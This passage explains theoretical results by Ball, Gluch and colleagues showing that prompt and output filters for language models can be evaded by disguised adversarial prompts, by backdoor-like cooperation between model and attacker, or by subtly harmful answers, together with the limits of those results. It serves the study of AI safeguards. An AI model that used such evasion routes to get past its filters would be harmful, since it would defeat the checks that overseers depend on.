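In all of these cases, a classifier can fail even with unlimited computing power. Other prompts can be identified as harmful from their text, but only after a long calculation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. A peer-reviewed version was published as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

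The theorem starts with any language model and any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. It states that a modified model exists, along with a source of adversarial prompts, such that

- the adversarial prompts lead the modified model to behave as the original would on an openly harmful prompt
- on harmless prompts, the two models almost always behave identically
- no filter that runs much faster than the modified model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones, except with a very small advantage.

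"Advantage" here means the difference between the shares of the two kinds of prompt that a filter blocks. If η is the largest advantage that a fast filter can have, then

miss rate + false-block rate ≥ 1 − η

With η = 1%, a filter that blocks 0.5% of the harmless prompts must miss at least 98.5% of the adversarial ones. This bound resembles the total variation limit, although the total variation distance may be close to 1. The modified model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, since it responds to them differently.

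The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a fixed amount of computation, even with many processors in parallel. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it. The filter also has no access to the model's weights when it runs, although its developers may query the model during training.

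In the theorem, a filter is "much faster" than the model if its running time grows more slowly than t^a, for some constant a between 0 and 1, where the model takes on the order of t steps per token. If a were one half and t were 10¹², the filter would have to take fewer than about a million steps. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than models such as GPT-5. But the theorem doesn't cover a filter whose running time is a fixed fraction of the model's, such as a hundredth.

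### How far the theorem reaches

Ball and colleagues describe the constructed models as behaving in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner". The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that GPT-5 or any other deployed model behaves this way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, claiming that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

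Ball and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the model is artificial. First, they argue that an outside body that can't inspect a model would need a filter that works for every possible model, and a single counterexample shows that no such filter exists. Second, they point to cases in cryptography where an apparently artificial weakness led to a real attack, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The first answer is stronger, but it doesn't apply to a company that builds a filter for its own model and can study its behaviour and weights.

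The adversarial prompts also fall outside most of the rewording sets discussed earlier. A human judge would not call one a paraphrase of a harmful request, because it looks like an ordinary harmless prompt to any reader who can't do the calculation. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict a bound for synonym swaps or for paraphrases that people recognise.

The theorem does not apply to a filter that uses as much computation as the model, or to one that reads the model's internal activations, as the classifiers in *The Entanglement Wall* do. In the second case, the model has already done the heavy computation. Neither approach has been proven to work. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals. In the 2025 version, they also ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model would still need the untrusted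 model, and how to align the filter itself. A company that trusts its own model to judge requests could use a second copy as the filter, but would have to pay for the extra computation.

Ball and colleagues prove that polynomial-time filters can fail even when they are slower than the model, if the attacker and the model share a secret key or the model has a public key. These results rely on more standard cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model built to cooperate with the attacker.

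A filter could also rewrite every prompt before the model reads it, for example by paraphrasing it. The corresponding theorem applies if some watermark, a hidden statistical signal in generated text, survives all the edits the filter may make. Its formal version again requires the attacker and the model to share a secret. No current watermark survives every possible edit, so the theorem doesn't rule out every filter of this kind.

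### Filtering the answers

An output filter has more information because it reads both the prompt and the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove that it can also fail, even if it runs for longer than the model. They show that for any sufficiently varied model, there is a modified model whose answers are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's ordinary answers. The proof again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

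This theorem constructs both the model and the measure of harm. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure, and evaluating it may take far more computation than either has available. The measure represents consequences that appear only once someone acts on an answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

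They also state that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. If a disguised prompt leads a model to write plain instructions for arson, a filter can detect and block those instructions, even though no fast filter could have recognised the prompt.
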